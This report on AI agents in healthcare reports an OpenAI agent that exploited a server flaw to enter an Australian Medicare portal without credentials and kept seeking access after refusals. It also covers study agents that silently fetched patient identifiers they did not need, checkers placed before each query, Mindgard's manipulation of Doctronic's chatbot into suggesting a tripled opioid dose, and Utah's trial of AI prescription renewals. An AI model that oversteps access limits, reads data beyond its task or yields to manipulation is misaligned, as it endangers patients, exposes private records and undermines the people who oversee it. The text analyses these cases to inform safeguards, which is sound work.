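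The policies also had a drawback. Under the plain instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the identity lookups that the other four tasks required, so an agent that never opens more than it needs may still fail to confirm which patient it is dealing with.

Under the formal policy, between 48% and 93% of the unnecessary fetches by the three weaker models left no identifier in the answer, so a hospital that reviewed only answers would have missed those fetches. The extra data did not clearly improve the answers. On a four-point scale, answers written after an unnecessary fetch scored between 0.002 and 0.137 points lower on average, differences small enough to be due to chance. This evidence is fairly weak because a language model scored the answers and a second one agreed with it only moderately.

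Silently accessing a patient's address during treatment may be legal, because HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard does not apply to treatment. Lee and colleagues therefore describe their test, which checks whether each query was necessary, as a stricter rule that a hospital could choose to impose on its agents. A hospital might do so because every identifier an agent fetches goes to whoever runs the model and may stay in that company's logs.

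### A check before each query

Instructions alone did not stop all of the models, so the researchers tried putting a checker between the agent and the data. The checker received the request, the policy and the agent's proposed query, but not the patient's data, and either allowed or blocked the query. They tested three versions on the same 5,188 proposed identity lookups, all from DeepSeek V4 Pro under the formal policy. Of these, 1,356 were unnecessary and 3,832 were necessary. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

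| Checker | Unnecessary lookups allowed | Necessary lookups blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, checking itself | 12 (0.9%) | 48 (1.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 22 (0.6%) |
| Fixed rule based on the type of task | 0 | 0 |

Silent access occurred in 3.72% of trials without a checker, in about 0.02% when the model checked itself, and in none with either of the other checkers.

This is further from a solution than it looks, because the researchers gave the checkers the same criterion they had used to label the tasks. The fixed rule used the labels themselves, so it could not be wrong. Dr Lind's question has no label, and two doctors might disagree about whether it requires the woman's address. Lee and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for cases where somebody has supplied the criterion. They tested the checkers on only one model's requests and did not include attempts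 to get round a refusal or instructions hidden in a record.

The share of wrongly blocked lookups is small, but in a hospital whose agents made 10,000 necessary identity lookups a day, between 57 and 125 would fail. Some failures would only cause delay, while others might leave an agent unable to confirm that a laboratory result belonged to the right patient. The actual number could be higher, because the researchers measured wrongful blocking only with plain and urgent requests.

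They recommend a logged way to override a refusal, since people tend to work around a block they can't override. Hospital experience with overrides suggests keeping that power with a person and counting how often staff use it. Their other, simpler recommendation is not to connect an agent to the identity tool if its job never requires it. This works when names and clinical facts are stored separately, as they were in the experiment. But in a real chart, the doctor's notes are full of names, and an agent that reads about the woman's fall may also learn who found her.

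### The Australian Medicare incident

All these controls assume that the agent requests data through the proper channel. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a non-public part of an Australian government health system without logging in. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened "during internal training and evaluation". The agent was not in clinical use.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, the agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a flaw that let it run instructions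 on the server without an account or password.

According to OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the agent then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported in September that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage".

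The company's statement that it found "no evidence" came from a review of its own agent, so the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, was right to support a separate investigation. Accounts differ on how much else the agent reached. *OpenAI’s Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026) names four government websites, including those of Victoria's health department and a crime statistics office in New South Wales, and reports that the agent accessed non-public files on several of them.

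| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email in a daily sweep of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the flaw exists | 88 |

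OpenAI found the incident by searching through billions of past training and evaluation runs, which may excuse part of the first delay. The 29 days between documenting the incident and sending the email are harder to explain. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not learn of it until nine days after it arrived.

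The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for incidents of this kind. It recommended that the government consider compulsory safety reporting by AI companies, with deadlines. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI conceded it had handled its response badly, and that in October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures.

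For a hospital, the agent's persistence matters most. Nobody had told it to break in, but Robinson quotes Albanese as saying it "didn't accept no for an answer". A clinical agent that is denied access to a psychiatric record might also look for another way to complete its task, and it would start inside the hospital's firewall with a valid credential. The hospital therefore has to enforce limits on the server that holds the records and fix that server's flaws, because the agent may not follow a rule that exists only in its instructions. The hospital also needs its own log of what agents do. Services Australia first heard of the access from the company whose agent was responsible.

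### Utah's prescription renewals

AI agents can violate privacy by reading records unnecessarily, and they can injure patients if they prescribe. Utah is the first American state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to Constantin (2026) in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. The state announced the trial with Doctronic, a telehealth company, in January 2026. The trial is meant to ease a shortage of clinicians, according to Yesil (2026) in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*.

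KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. This is weaker than clearance, for which the FDA would have examined evidence that the software works.

Under the plan that the state and the company announced, a patient who already takes a drug asks the chatbot for a renewal and answers its questions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they go to a pharmacy. After that, the software can renew drugs in that class without a physician approving each one first. The main safeguards limit what the software may do:

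- It can only renew existing prescriptions, for about 190 common drugs.
- Painkillers open to misuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections are excluded.
- It refers uncertain cases to a physician.
- Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI system.

Before the trial, Doctronic told the state that its system's treatment plans had matched physicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The figure is encouraging, but urgent care differs from renewing a drug that somebody has taken for years. Agreement with a physician also does not prove that the plan was right.

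The 250 reviews give more relevant evidence, though less than the number suggests. If physicians find no serious error in n cases, the true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/n:

3 / 250 = 1.2%.

That would allow up to 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, physicians would have to review about 30,000 renewals in the class without finding a serious error. The calculation also assumes that they catch every error. In the simulation with patient messages, physicians missed two thirds of the errors in AI drafts. If physicians reviewing renewals missed the same share, finding no serious errors in 250 cases would be compatible with an error rate as high as 3.6%.

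In March 2026 the security company Mindgard reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into giving unsafe medical advice, including a tripled dose of an opioid in a draft note for a clinician. Doctronic replied that the Utah programme excludes controlled drugs whatever the chatbot writes. That is a good answer for opioids, because a fixed list in separate software does not depend on the model following instructions. It is less reassuring for the 190 drugs the system may renew, since a patient who can mislead the chatbot about a side effect or a recent test might obtain a drug that has become dangerous for them.

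In July, Constantin reported that Utah's medical board wanted the trial halted. The board's view deserves weight because its members know how renewals go wrong. A renewal is often the only time a doctor notices that a patient needs a kidney test or should have stopped a drug years ago. But many doctors approve renewals in a few seconds, and a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure tablets. A fair trial would compare the software with the care patients receive now, including renewals that come too late.

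### Widening an agent's authority, or signing every act

Utah's plan is an example of staged autonomy, in which software gains authority as evidence about it accumulates. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels. At the first, the AI only watches and raises alerts. At the second, it makes recommendations, and a person reviews all of them. At the third, it may act directly, but only in clearly defined uses and under continuing supervision.

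At the first level, Dr Lind's agent would alert her that nobody has decided whether to restart the blood thinner. At the second, it would draft the order for her to sign. At the third, it might book the follow-up blood test itself, but she would still decide whether to restart the drug.

The best reason to widen the agent's authority is that reviewers have limited attention. If Dr Lind must approve every booking and every query, she will soon approve them without reading, and the evidence on routine approval suggests that she would miss many errors. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose that people check the findings where a mistake would do the most harm, and that a stronger model filter out the first AI's false alarms before they reach the human reviewer. This should reduce the reviewer's load, although two models trained on similar data may overlook the same error.

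Supporters of sign-off on every consequential act can accept that reviewers are fallible, because even a poor check stops some errors and leaves a named person whom the patient can question. Sign-off also limits how far a mistake spreads. A doctor who misunderstands a drug affects her own patients, but a faulty agent may repeat the mistake for everyone in the state before anybody notices. Public discussion leans towards this side. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,514 Reddit posts about the risks of healthcare AI and found that human oversight was the most common concern, at 31.6%. This shows what people worry about, but not how much harm oversight prevents.

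Much of the disagreement is about which acts count as consequential. Booking a blood test is easy to undo, and a hospital could learn from a thousand bookings whether its agent does this well. Restarting a blood thinner after a head bleed can kill the patient before anybody reviews the decision, and a hospital sees too few such cases to estimate a small error rate. The case for staged autonomy is therefore strongest for frequent, reversible acts whose results somebody checks, and the case for sign-off is strongest for rare and dangerous ones. Prescription renewals fall in between because they are frequent and mostly harmless, but a wrong one may harm the patient for months before anyone connects the harm with the drug.

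Evidence about an agent also goes out of date. The first 250 renewals in a class test a particular model with particular instructions, and vendors change both. After an update, the software could keep its authority without the evidence that supported it. PACS-AI deals with a similar problem by returning a model to silent mode when its performance worsens. A rule for prescribing agents could require physicians to review every renewal again after each substantial update, until the new version had built up its own record. Vendors would have to spend time and money on this with every release, and might be tempted to describe large changes as small ones.
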